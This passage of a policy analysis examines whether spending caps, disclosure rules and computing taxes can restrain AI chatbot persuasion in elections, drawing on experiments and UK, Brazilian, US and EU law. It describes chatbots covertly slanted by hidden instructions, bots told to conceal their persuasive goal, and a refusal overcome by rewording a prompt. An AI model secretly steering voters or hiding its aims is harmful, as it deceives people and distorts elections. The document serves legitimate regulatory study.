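A spending cap restrains a campaign only if the campaign would otherwise spend more than the cap allows. If the campaign runs out of voters willing to talk before its spending reaches the cap, the cap has no effect on how many conversations it holds. If persuasion is cheap enough, a campaign can swing an election without coming near the cap.

### A test for any cap

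A campaign that spent the full amount allowed by the cap, K, on one method could persuade K/C voters, where C is the cost per persuaded voter. An analyst should compare that number with how many voters the campaign must persuade to change the result, and with how many it could persuade if every willing voter had a conversation.

Suppose a candidate with a $20,000 cap is 800 votes behind in a district of 40,000 voters. The candidate can win by persuading 401 of the leader's supporters to switch. The table uses estimates by Chen and colleagues of $100 per persuaded voter for a video advertisement and $74 for a chatbot conversation that starts with a Meta advertisement. If the campaign didn't have to pay for voters' attention, the only cost would be their estimate of 5 cents of computing per conversation. Dividing that by their lasting effect of 5 percentage points gives $1 per persuaded voter.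 The table assumes that 1% of voters accept an invitation to chat and that a quarter ask a chatbot about the race without prompting.

| | Video advertisement | Conversation by invitation | Conversation the voter starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per persuaded voter | $100 | $74 | $1 |
| Persuaded voters the cap allows | 200 | 270 | 20,000 |
| People available | 40,000, many times over | 400 | 10,000 |
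| Persuaded voters if everyone available takes part once | 20 | 20 | 500 |
| Cost of reaching them all once | $2,000 | $1,480 | $500 |
| What runs out first | Money, after ten views each | Willing voters | Willing voters |
| Enough to win? | No | No | Yes |

The cap limits only the advertising. Even if the tenth view worked as well as the first, $20,000 of advertisements would persuade only 200 people. Spending on invited conversations stops at about $1,500 because nobody else replies, so a higher cap would not produce more of them. In the last column, a persuader could change the result by spending 2.5% of the cap. But a lasting effect of 5 points is a high estimate for a contest between candidates. If one conversation in a hundred persuaded a voter, the same 10,000 conversations would persuade 100 people, enough to overturn a lead of just under 200 votes but not one of 800.

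The cap no longer protects the result if persuading a voter costs less than the break-even cost, which is K divided by the number of voters the campaign needs. Here, that is $20,000 divided by 401, or about $50. If the persuaded voters would otherwise have stayed at home or backed a minor candidate, the campaign needs 801 of them, and the break-even cost falls to about $25. Both figures assume that enough people are willing to listen.

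Another calculation shows whether the cap restricts a method at all. If n people are willing to have a conversation, and each conversation costs A for attention and I for inference, the cap binds when

K < n × (A + I)

The right-hand side is the cost of talking to everyone who is willing. The persuasive effect doesn't appear because it raises the number of votes a campaign can win under the cap and the number it could win by talking to everyone willing by the same proportion. A more persuasive chatbot therefore gives a campaign more influence under the cap, but doesn't change whether the cap binds. At $3.68 per conversation, a $20,000 cap would stop conversations only if more than about 5,400 people, or 14% of the district, were willing to talk.

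The result is similar under a real British limit. Hounslow Council's *Candidate Spending Limits* lists a limit of £17,619.92 per candidate in Brentford & Isleworth, a London constituency with 77,874 electors. Advertising to every elector would start about 295 conversations at the response rate of Chen and colleagues' unpaid advertisement. It would cost about £835 (at $1.30 to the pound), less than 5% of the limit. On the earlier middle estimates, those conversations would persuade about three people, fewer than Labour's 15-vote majority in Hendon, the closest seat in the 2024 general election.

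### Equal spending, unequal influence

Spotlight on Corruption's *Why we need stronger spending rules for political parties at elections* (2026) quotes the law professor Keith Ewing, who likened an election without spending limits to a race between a bicycle and a sports car. Even when a cap gives both sides the same budget, they can still pay different prices for each persuaded voter.

In the contest model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the voters persuaded. If both sides spend up to the cap K, side 1 persuades K/c1 voters and side 2 persuades K/c2, where c1 and c2 are their costs per persuaded voter. Side 1's chance of winning is then c2/(c1 + c2), the same as it would be without a cap. The next table continues the earlier example, in which the prize is worth $20 million and side 1 pays half as much per persuaded voter as side 2.

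| | No cap | $1 million cap | Same cap, both costs halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending by each side | $4.4 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Voters side 1 persuades | 14,815 | 3,333 | 6,667 |
| Voters side 2 persuades | 7,407 | 1,667 | 3,333 |
| Side 1's lead | 7,407 | 1,667 | 3,333 |
| Side 1's chance of winning | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The cap cuts side 1's lead by more than three quarters, from 7,407 to 1,667, a benefit the last row doesn't show. In a real election, the smaller lead is less likely to decide the result. But the lead under a cap is K × (1/c1 − 1/c2), so it doubles when both costs halve. To keep the lead the same, lawmakers would have to halve the cap too.

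Equal spending didn't guarantee equal influence before AI either. *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2017) fits a contest model to Brazilian mayoral elections and estimates that the incumbent would be the most likely to win if every candidate in a town spent the same amount.

Their model also allows for spending that escapes the cap. As Fouirnaies (2018), in *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Electoral Competition?*, summarises it, a candidate's total campaign input is

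y = a × x + b × z

where x is spending under the cap, z is spending outside it, and a and b measure how effective each kind is. The model assumes that a is greater than b, so money works better inside the capped campaign than outside it.

Cheap AI could weaken that assumption. Suppose two candidates each spend $20,000 under the cap, and one of them also has $20,000 to spend outside it. If the outside money is a quarter as effective as money spent under the cap, that candidate's chance of winning rises from 50% to 56%. If it is equally effective, the chance rises to 67%. If it were more effective, candidates would prefer to spend outside the cap, and the cap would achieve nothing.

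### What caps did before AI

The best evidence from Britain comes from changes to the formula for candidates' spending limits. Since 1883, the law has allowed candidates a lump sum plus an amount for each elector, and for much of that time it allowed considerably more in rural seats. Several reforms cut the rural allowance by more than the urban one, and Fouirnaies used them to compare how elections changed in the two kinds of seat between 1885 and 2010.

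Raising the limit by £100,000, in 2018 prices, increased the cost of the average campaign by about £43,000. It also reduced the number of candidates by 0.3 to 0.4 per seat and raised the incumbent's share of the vote by about 15 percentage points. These effects look large partly because the average limit over the period was only £38,000. If the effect is proportional, a £5,000 increase would add only about 0.7 points to the incumbent's share. A separate comparison of individual candidates before and after they won office found that a £100,000 increase was associated with only 2 extra points of incumbency advantage.

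*How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (2020), the published version of Fouirnaies's study, extends the data to 2019 and finds that the extra spending went mainly on advertising, so British caps seem to have worked largely by limiting how much attention candidates could buy.

In Brazil, a 2015 law capped spending in each town's mayoral race at the greater of R$100,000 (about $30,000) and 70% of the highest amount anyone had spent there in the previous election. Officials then adjusted the two kinds of cap for inflation over different periods. As a result, towns just above the point where the 70% rule took over had caps about 25% higher than otherwise similar towns just below it. Avis and colleagues found that the lower caps led to 9% more candidates, who were on average 40% less wealthy, and cut re-election rates by 11 percentage points. The published version, *Money and Politics*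 (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022), confirms the direction of these effects but finds no significant short-run improvement in policy outcomes such as health and education.

AI conversations would probably not have undermined the Brazilian caps, because mayoral candidates would have had little reason to switch to them. The 2017 version estimates that one more vote cost the average challenger $6.60 and the average incumbent $8.10. The estimates given earlier for AI conversations by text start at about $90 per persuaded voter, though those are at American prices.

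In Britain, the cap on candidates no longer binds in most races. According to CEPR, a network of economists, candidates spent 75% of the legal maximum on average from 1885 to 1911, but only about a third in recent elections. Candidates in close races may still spend nearly the maximum. National parties come closer to their limit. Spotlight on Corruption reports that Labour spent £30 million in 2024, when the limit was £34 million. About a third of that spending would have exceeded the previous limit of £19.5 million.

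### What counts towards the limit

A cap limits only the spending that the law counts toward it. The table shows how the law would probably treat four ways of using AI in UK, Brazilian and US federal elections. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules before chatbots existed, so courts may interpret some of them differently.

| | UK | Brazil | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free or discounted model access for a candidate | Counts if the discount exceeds 10% and is worth more than £50 | Companies may not donate it | Companies may not donate it, but may offer their usual commercial discounts |
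| Downloaded model on a volunteer's own computer | Does not count | May count at an estimated value | Generally does not count as a contribution |
| Outside group below the reporting threshold | Up to £700 on a candidate; up to £20,000 in England on wider campaigns | No separate allowance for groups; individual voters may spend about R$1,064 | No spending limit; no report up to $250 |
| A chatbot company's own slant | May count, but the computing could cost less than £700 | Unclear | Legal without limit if independent of the candidate |

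### The UK

British law sets separate limits for candidates, parties and outside campaigners. The Institute for Government's *How is election spending regulated in the UK?* explains that in the 365 days before a general election, a party may spend £54,010 for each seat it contests, or just over £34 million if it contests all 632 seats in Great Britain. A party can concentrate that money on a few marginal seats, so Spotlight on Corruption wants a separate limit on party spending in each constituency. According to Erskine May's *Election campaigns*, the limit for a party contesting seats in England is at least £1,458,440. A party whose only English candidate stood in Brentford could therefore spend about 83 times that candidate's own limit there, provided it promoted the party rather than the candidate.

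If a company gives a candidate something free or at a large discount, the law counts the saving as notional spending. Free access to a model would be worth very little. At the prices given earlier, 295 long conversations would cost about 50 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5 and $37 on Claude Fable 5.2, both less than the £50 minimum. Free promotion would be worth far more. If a company promoted a candidate's chatbot to its users and 5,000 of them talked to it, the promotion would be worth about £14,000 at the price Chen and colleagues paid for attention, which is most of the Brentford limit.

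The *Representation of the People Act 1983* does not count unpaid work that people do for a candidate in their own time, or computing equipment that they bought mainly for personal use and lend for free. A volunteer could therefore run an open-weight model on a laptop without using any of the candidate's allowance, though the candidate would still have to count the advertisements that brought voters to it. Replacing paid staff would save more, because candidates have to count staff costs. Parties don't have to count them, so a party that replaced employees with a vendor's bot would bring more of its spending under the cap.

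Outside groups may spend much less on supporting or attacking a particular candidate. Section 75 of the Act limits anyone without written permission from the candidate's agent to £700 per parliamentary candidate, and people who follow a "concerted plan" must share one allowance. If a group has to buy attention, £700 pays for about 250 conversations, enough to persuade two or three people. If attention is free and a long exchange on Haiku costs 0.17 cents, £700 pays for about 535,000 conversations, or seven with every elector in Brentford.

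A group that campaigns more widely, for example for a party, must register and report its spending only if it spends more than £20,000 in England or £10,000 in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. At the advertising price, £20,000 buys about 7,000 conversations, enough to persuade about 70 people. At 5 cents per conversation, it buys 520,000, enough to persuade 5,200. Because the threshold is a sum of money, a group can persuade more people without reporting its spending as conversations get cheaper.

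If a chatbot company secretly promoted a candidate, it might also be subject to the £700 limit. The Act exempts what newspapers and licensed broadcasters publish about an election, but its exemptions do not mention chatbots. The company's spending would be hard to measure. Processing the hidden instruction from the stealth experiment described earlier would cost about half a cent per person over eight weeks, or about £300 for all the electors in Brentford, so the company could stay within the limit even if regulators counted all the computing.

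A national campaign would be harder to keep within these rules. Foreign organisations may spend no more than £700 on campaigning, and an American company would exceed that limit after applying the instruction to about 180,000 people. But the rules cover only spending that a reasonable observer would regard as intended to promote particular parties or candidates. To enforce them, regulators would have to discover the hidden instruction.

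Spending before the regulated period begins is a way around a cap, but it works less well for AI conversations than for data. The effect of a conversation fades, so persuading voters a year before the vote costs nearly three times as much as persuading them a month before. Data does not lose its usefulness in the same way. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official advisory body quoted by Spotlight on Corruption, warned that parties build up datasets over time and later use them to target voters. Spotlight favours annual spending limits, which Australia has adopted.

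Picton and Hawley (2026) report in *Loose ends* that in late November 2026 the House of Lords was about to examine the political finance provisions of the Representation of the People Bill, to which the government had already tabled almost 300 amendments. The head of the Electoral Commission, which regulates party spending, welcomed the Bill but said several of those provisions should be stronger. Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) records that the House of Commons considered a ban on political donations in cryptocurrency.

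The Bill would also raise the commission's maximum fine from £20,000 to £500,000. For a party that overspent by £1 million, the maximum fine would rise from 2% of the excess to 50%. That would make breaking the limit riskier, but would not change how many voters a party could persuade without breaking it.

### Brazil and the United States

Brazilian law closes some gaps that British law leaves open. Avis and colleagues report that the cap includes donations in kind, at an estimated value, and spending by parties on a candidate's behalf. Brazil's Supreme Court banned corporate donations in 2015, so a company could not lawfully give a campaign free model access. Brazil also has no equivalent of American political action committees, which raise and spend money to influence elections. But Article 27 of its 1997 elections law lets any voter spend about R$1,064 supporting a candidate without reporting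 it.

Strict accounting works best when somebody gives something to a campaign. Brazilian candidates and parties must report each transaction within 72 hours, but if a company slanted its chatbot's answers on its own initiative, there would be no transaction to report. Prosecutors might argue that the slant was an illegal corporate donation, but they would have to show that the company had given the candidate something of value.

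The United States usually has no spending cap K to use in the test. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down limits on spending by candidates and independent groups but upheld limits on contributions. Presidential candidates can still agree to a spending limit in return for public money. OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) lists later decisions that loosened the rules further. In 2010, *Citizens United* gave corporations the right to unlimited election spending, and in 2011 the Court rejected an Arizona scheme that gave extra public money to candidates with less funding.

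On June 30, 2026, the Court also struck down limits on what parties spend in coordination with their candidates, in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote the 6–3 majority opinion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court opens floodgates to more coordinated campaign spending*. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the Court now accepts only one reason for restricting campaign finance, which is to prevent the corrupt exchange of contributions for official action, or the appearance of it. A cap meant to equalise influence between a campaign with cheap AI and one without it would therefore almost certainly fail.

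The decision leaves in place the limits on contributions and the rules requiring parties and candidates to disclose what they receive and spend. But a national party can now pay for a candidate's entire AI texting operation and plan it with the candidate. Covington expects the balance of spending power to shift towards the national parties (*Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, 2026).

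The main legal question for a chatbot company is whether it coordinates with the candidate. Slanting the chatbot's answers at a campaign's request could be an illegal corporate contribution. A company acting alone could spend as much as it liked, although it might have to report spending above $250 if the chatbot openly urged people to vote for someone. It might also claim the exemption for news and commentary, but it is unclear whether a chatbot's answers would qualify.

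### Whether lower caps would help

Most campaigns still have to pay to get voters' attention, so caps can still restrain them. After talking to every willing voter in Brentford, a candidate would have 95% of the allowance left and would probably want to spend it on leaflets and advertisements. The cap could then limit the campaign's total spending without limiting its use of the chatbot. Spotlight on Corruption also argues that caps make parties less reliant on wealthy donors, a benefit that doesn't depend on what a vote costs.

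The same briefing argues that limits need not rise with inflation, because cheaper digital campaigning is likely to reduce the cost of elections. When MPs cut the rural allowance in the first half of the twentieth century, their main argument, according to Fouirnaies, was that better transport and communications had made rural campaigning cheaper. In 2023, however, the government raised the party limit by 80% to account for inflation since 2000.

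Cheaper communication alone is a weak reason to cut a spending cap deeply. In the study of British and French elections described earlier, the price of a vote stayed fairly stable for most parties even as the internet spread. A modest cut might be justified if AI lowered the cost of persuasion for every campaign. If that cost fell to $74 per voter, lawmakers would have to reduce a $20,000 cap to $14,800 to keep a campaign from persuading more than 200 voters within it.

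At $1 per persuaded voter, the same calculation gives a cap of $200. That wouldn't pay for a candidate's leaflets, and the cap wouldn't apply to a chatbot company that promoted a candidate on its own initiative. Cutting the cap that far would silence campaigns that have to buy attention and increase the relative influence of a company that gets it for free.

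## Testing what a disclosure rule changes

A disclosure rule might restrain a campaign even when AI conversations cost too little for a spending cap to matter, because it affects how voters respond instead of how much the campaign can spend. Its effect on the cost per persuaded voter depends on whether the campaign must tell voters that they are talking to a machine, tell them who is paying and what the payer wants, or keep a record of what the machine said.

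A label lowers the immediate effect, E, if it makes people more sceptical, and raises the attention cost, A, if it discourages replies. A record that voters never see doesn't directly change E or A, but it helps regulators catch a campaign that lies.

### Telling voters they are talking to a machine

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0.

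Some earlier studies did find a penalty for AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people's views changed, and a message that people rate as less persuasive can still change their views just as much.

The result also holds for conversations. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults chatted with an OpenAI model that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a card and a permanent banner identifying the chatbot as AI. The researchers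 could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, including the one without a label, 98–99% of participants knew they had talked to a chatbot. People could more easily mistake short text messages for a volunteer's, so a label on those might surprise more of them. Even then, it might have little effect, since Chen and colleagues' chatbot was about as persuasive when it posed as a human.

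People may have a right to know that they are talking to a machine, but there is little reason to expect that telling them would make persuasion more expensive.

### Telling voters what the machine wants

A third group in the British experiment saw the same card with more information. It warned that the chatbot had been told to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted its instructions, including one not to reveal its goal. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, half as much as without a label. The estimated effect of the warning was negative for all 60 policies.

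Halving the effect would double the earlier central estimate for AI texting on an unfamiliar policy, from $90 to $180. The presidential estimate of $600 to $1,200 should not double, because participants in the experiments it comes from, by Lin and colleagues, already knew the AI would try to persuade them.

An ordinary label might have less effect than the card in the experiment, which participants had to keep on screen for at least ten seconds. The card's text also revealed that the chatbot was hiding something. If a campaign didn't instruct its chatbot to conceal its goal, its label would have no concealment to reveal. The experiment can't show how much of the reduction came from revealing the concealment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that people may pay less attention to such notices as they get used to them.

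*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that disclosure had a much weaker effect in a shopping experiment. In it, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". People who used a search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, compared with 61.2% for people who used a chatbot told to promote those books. Warning people in advance and labelling the sponsored books lowered the chatbot's figure only to 55.5%, a difference that chance could explain. The true reduction could be as large as 12 points, but that is only about a third of the gap between the chatbot and the search engine.

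People may resist a political argument more than a book recommendation. The warnings also differed, since the shoppers learned that the chatbot would promote some products but did not see its instructions.

When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intent, people chose sponsored books only 40.7% of the time. Open, labeled promotion therefore worked better than secret promotion. If politics works the same way, a company that owns a popular chatbot could gain influence by complying with a disclosure rule and arguing openly. The rule would still let users and rivals see what the company was doing.

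Neither experiment tested a sponsor's name on its own, so the effect of a plain "paid for by" notice on a chatbot's persuasiveness remains unknown.

### Whether labelled invitations get fewer replies

Participants in the British study had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas a voter can ignore an unwanted text. Of the 1,025 people who reached a card, 15 left before the chat began, and 10 of those had seen the longer warning. These numbers are too small to show whether the warning drove people away.

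*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the closest evidence on replies. The study gave 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons a description of a campaign's approach and asked how interested they would be in taking part, on a scale from 1 to 7. Replacing a human campaigner with an AI chatbot barely changed average interest (+0.02 points in the United States and −0.03 in Britain). Saying that the aim was to persuade rather than inform lowered interest by 0.18 points in the United States (about 5% of the average answer), which was not statistically significant, and by 0.23 points in Britain (about 6%).

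Survey answers don't reliably predict whether people will reply to a text. The average answer was near the middle of the scale, but only about one person in a hundred replies to a real campaign text.

Participants thought worse of organisations that used AI, and they were more inclined to avoid future campaign contact, by 0.38 points in the United States and 0.50 in Britain. If they do avoid contact, the first campaigns to use labelled bots could raise the cost of getting voters' attention for everyone who texts them later.

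Vendors also seem to expect disclosure to have a downside. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that clients are reluctant to publicise their use of AI, partly because they don't know how the public will react. Josh Justice, who runs the conventional texting company Peerly, thinks campaigns should tell voters immediately that they are talking to a persuasive bot, though his company competes with the firms that sell such bots.

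A campaign could test the effect of a disclosure cheaply by randomly adding one to some of its first texts. It would need to text roughly 24,000 people with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the reply rate from 0.9% to about 0.7%. The test would cost about $1,450 at 3 cents for a two-segment text. The group in Wisconsin texted 1.1 million people, more than 20 times as many as the test would need.

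The table shows what different results would mean for a campaign on an unfamiliar policy that sends 110,000 texts. Without a label, the campaign gets 1,000 conversations at $3.60 each, including $3.30 for invitations, and one conversation in 25 persuades someone. The one-quarter drop in replies is an assumption.

| Disclosure | Conversations | Persuaded voters | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
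| None, or an AI label that changes nothing | 1,000 | 40 | $90 |
| AI label that cuts replies by a quarter | 750 | 30 | $118 |
| AI label that makes each invitation one segment longer | 1,000 | 40 | $131 |
| Persuasive purpose, revealed after the voter replies | 1,000 | 20 | $180 |
| Persuasive purpose, revealed in the first text, with a quarter fewer replies | 750 | 15 | $235 |

The third row shows that a label can raise costs even if voters ignore it. An extra segment costs 1.5 cents, and the campaign pays for 110 of them to get one reply, which adds $1.65 per reply. Requiring long wording would in effect charge campaigns for each contact, while a short phrase or abbreviation would avoid most of that cost.

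If a persuader gets voters' attention for free and spends 50 cents on computing for each voter persuaded, doubling that cost to a dollar won't deter them. But halving the effect of each conversation also halves the number of people persuaded, and cheaper computing can't make up for that once everyone willing to talk has done so.

### What the rules require in December 2026

Most of the rules in force require a persuader to disclose that it is using AI or to identify the sponsor. In the British experiment, the only disclosure that substantially reduced persuasion was showing voters the chatbot's instructions to persuade them. None of the rules below clearly requires a private chatbot to do this.

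| Jurisdiction | Main duty | Does it cover an AI conversation by text? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Do not use a bot's false identity to deceive voters; disclosure removes liability | Doubtful |
| North Dakota | Put a fixed disclaimer on political content that uses AI to impersonate a human's appearance or voice | Probably not; a voice call might count |
| New Jersey (proposed) | Disclose AI before a chatbot gives information about elections or candidates | Yes |
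| EU, AI Act | Tell people they are interacting with AI | Yes, unless it is obvious |
| EU, political advertising regulation | Label political advertisements, name the sponsor and explain any targeting | The invitation may count; the conversation is doubtful |
| UK | Name the promoter of digital campaign material | Unclear for private replies |
| US, federal | State who paid for certain public communications | Unclear |

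NPR reports that campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people, in the first message, if they are talking to a virtual assistant. The laws are narrower than that. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as published by Public.Law, prohibits using a bot with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and influence their vote. A campaign that hid the bot but told the truth about its candidate might not break this law.

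The definitions in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* further limit the law to public-facing websites and applications, which may exclude ordinary text messages. They define a bot as an account whose actions are all or substantially all automated, so a vendor might argue that an exchange a person started doesn't qualify.

California legislators tried to close these gaps with a bill that would have required every bot to identify itself before any interaction and to answer truthfully when asked whether it was human (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 410*, 2025). The Assembly passed it 77 to 2, but a committee held it back in August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).

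The same committee analysis describes an existing California rule that could affect AI phone calls more. A live person must introduce the call and ask for consent before an automatic dialling device plays a prerecorded message. Applying that rule to AI callers would bring back some of the labour cost that the technology removes. However, the rule may not cover a model that talks live, because the model isn't playing a recording.

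The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) requires political content that uses AI to "visually or audibly impersonate a human" to carry the words "THIS CONTENT GENERATED BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE." The law exempts content that uses AI solely to generate text, so a texting bot seems to be exempt. It took effect on August 1, 2025, according to State and Federal Communications' *North Dakota Legislature Adjourns Sine Die* (2025).

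New Jersey's bill, A4729, fits campaign chatbots much better. *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026), by the law firm O'Toole Scrivo, says the bill covers chatbots that tell voters about a candidate's accomplishments, qualifications or policy positions, or give practical information such as polling hours. It would apply even to school-district races. The penalty would be $6,000 for a first offence and $12,000 for each later one. If every undisclosed conversation counted as an offence, the penalties for 10,000 conversations could total about $120 million. A single $6,000 penalty, however, would be less than the price of 1,700 conversations. Legilist's *A 4729* (2026) lists the bill as still in the Assembly's appropriations committee, which received it on May 11.

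Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. It requires chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Nearly everyone in the British experiment recognised the chatbot without a label, so the exception could cover many chat pages.

Regulation 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising, goes further. Advertisements must carry a label and name their sponsor, and campaigns that use personal data to target people must also explain how they selected them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the regulation doesn't govern chatbots, but recommend it as a model for rules that would. A court might apply it to some chatbots anyway, because its definition of political advertising includes messages delivered by any means.

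In the UK, the Elections Act 2022 requires an imprint on paid digital campaign material, and on unpaid material from parties, candidates and certain other campaigners. The imprint names the promoter and anyone they are acting for, but it doesn't have to mention AI. An advertisement inviting voters to chat would need an imprint, but a reply to a single voter may not count as published material.

### Conversations that all differ

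US federal disclaimer rules cover public communications, including telephone banks. FindLaw's *Telephone bank* defines a telephone bank as more than 500 calls "of an identical or substantially similar nature" within 30 days. Calls are substantially similar if they share much the same template or language and differ only in ways that don't matter, such as the recipient's name, occupation or location. The Federal Election Commission (2012) uses the same test for mass mailings, in wording that dates from 2002.

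An AI caller could discuss taxes with one voter and immigration with the next. Those calls differ by much more than a name, so a campaign could argue that they are not substantially similar and need no disclaimer.

There are good arguments against that reading. Volunteers who work from a script also vary what they say when voters ask questions, and their calls presumably still count as a telephone bank. The definition also refers to the "nature" of the calls, which suggests that their purpose and structure matter as well as their exact words. An AI caller's instructions arguably serve as its template. If it makes more than 500 calls with the same introduction and promotes the same candidate, the definition probably covers them.

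The case gets weaker if the model writes a new opening for each voter and chooses the subject based on the voter's data, which a campaign could do for a fraction of a cent per call. The definition also excludes email and internet communications sent over telephone lines, so it wouldn't cover a chat page, however similar the conversations were. It refers only to telephone calls, so it's unclear whether it covers texts.

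Regulators could remove most of this doubt by counting together all the conversations that one sponsor's system holds to promote the same candidate or cause. Changing the wording would then not affect whether the sponsor needed a disclaimer.

### What a public archive misses

If a disclosure rule makes chatbots less persuasive, campaigns that break it gain an advantage. Suppose revealing a chatbot's purpose doubles the cost per persuaded voter, and only one of two otherwise equal campaigns complies. In the contest model used earlier, the complying campaign's chance of winning falls from 50% to 33%. A regulator therefore needs a way to check that campaigns use the label, especially if the label greatly reduces persuasion.

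Public advertising archives are little help in tracking what chatbots tell voters. They work because many people see the same advertisement, so one stored copy shows what all of them saw. When Chen and colleagues advertised their chatbot on Meta, an archive could have stored the advertisement but not the conversations that followed. If a campaign invites voters to chat by text message, a platform's archive wouldn't contain even the invitation, because texts don't pass through an advertising platform.

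Regulators could instead require campaigns to file the chatbot's instructions, along with any scripts and briefing material. One filing would cover thousands of conversations and reveal nothing about the voters. They could also give the instructions to a chatbot and see what it says to simulated voters. At the prices given earlier, a thousand long test conversations would cost about $127 even on Claude Fable 5.2, plus the cost of simulating the voters.

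The campaign would have to file the exact wording and the model version. In a trial before the British experiment, the chatbot refused to argue for a flat tax in five of ten runs. After Rauchfleisch and Jungherr slightly softened a phrase about people on lower incomes, it complied in all ten. A summary such as "the chatbot promotes a flat tax" would have described both wordings.

Campaigns may object to publishing their instructions during an election because rivals could copy them. A rule that required campaigns to give the instructions to the regulator immediately, and to the public only after the vote, would avoid this problem. Later publication would also let small campaigns learn from tests that only vendors and national parties can afford.

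Even complete instructions may not reveal what a chatbot told voters. Models make false claims that nobody asked for, and a company can train a political slant into a model without putting it in the instructions. A regulator would need actual conversations to check for false claims, but not many. If a chatbot breaks a rule in one conversation in a hundred, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one violation. The regulator would have to choose the sample, because a campaign could leave out the worst conversations.

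Transcripts are much more sensitive than instructions. They can contain a voter's phone number, political opinions and family circumstances, and may identify the voter even with the name removed. Santalucia told NPR that some people talk to his company's agent for hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warns that people who come to see a chatbot as human-like may become less careful about what they share. Some voters might stop replying if they knew an official could read the conversation, which would raise A.

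Privacy law may also limit how long campaigns can keep transcripts. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes a second New Jersey bill, A5607, that would restrict the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling, and generally limit their retention to two years. Two years is long enough to investigate most complaints about an election. The limits on use could matter more than the retention limit to campaigns that want to reuse what voters tell their bots.

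The best compromise is probably for campaigns to publish their instructions and keep transcripts confidential. They would store the transcripts securely for a fixed period, give the regulator a random sample, and release others only in response to a complaint or court order. Voters could still publish their own conversations, which they often have on their phones.

The sample would need to be smaller for small campaigns. If a reviewer earning $20 an hour spends ten minutes on each transcript, reading 300 costs $1,000. That is 10 cents per conversation for a campaign that holds 10,000. For a local candidate who holds 400, it is $2.50 per conversation, and officials would read three quarters of the candidate's conversations with voters.

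## Testing charges and limits on computing and contact

A regulator who doubts that caps and labels will restrain AI persuasion could try to make each conversation more expensive by putting a charge on the computing behind it or on the message that invites the voter. If a campaign pays for attention, even a tiny charge on contact can matter, but a charge on computing has to be enormous to have an effect.

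### Charging for computing

Chen and colleagues paid $3.68 for each conversation, of which about 5 cents went on inference. To raise the total by 10%, or about 37 cents, a government would have to tax inference at about 740%. The cost per persuaded voter would then rise only from $74 to $81.

Everyone else who used the model would pay the same rate, unless the tax authority could identify the political conversations. The short exchange priced earlier has 375 output tokens, so a charge of 37 cents equals about $990 per million tokens. Anthropic charges $40 per million for output from Claude Fable 5.2. A programmer whose model wrote 100,000 tokens in a day would owe $99 in tax.

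A tax on advertising could add the same amount at a much more ordinary rate. The campaign spent $3.63 per conversation on Meta advertisements, so a 10% tax on them would add 36 cents. The table compares the options, assuming that the persuader pays the whole charge and that one conversation in 20 persuades somebody.

| Charge | Added to a $3.68 conversation | Cost per persuaded voter if the campaign buys attention | Cost if attention is free |
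|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $74 | $1.00 |
| 2% on tokens | 0.1 cents | $74 | $1.02 |
| 10% on tokens | 0.5 cents | $74 | $1.10 |
| 740% on tokens | 37 cents | $81 | $8.40 |
| 10% on advertising | 36 cents | $81 | $1.00 |

The 740% tax has its largest effect where attention is free, but even there a persuaded voter would cost only about a ninth of what the campaign paid before the tax. The advertising tax widens that gap because it doesn't affect a persuader who gets attention for free.

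A charge per token might have more effect on how chatbots write, but only if it were very high. Long, instant replies persuade about 43% more than short, slow ones but use nearly six times as many output tokens. On those figures, a campaign that buys attention would do better with short replies only if the charge reached about $840 per million output tokens, 21 times Fable's price.

### The token taxes that lawmakers have proposed

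Actual proposals are far smaller and are meant to raise money and protect jobs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a levy of about 3% of AI revenue in a May 2025 interview with Axios. By the following summer, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), progressives were proposing measures ranging from taxes on tokens to an excise tax on data centers' energy use.

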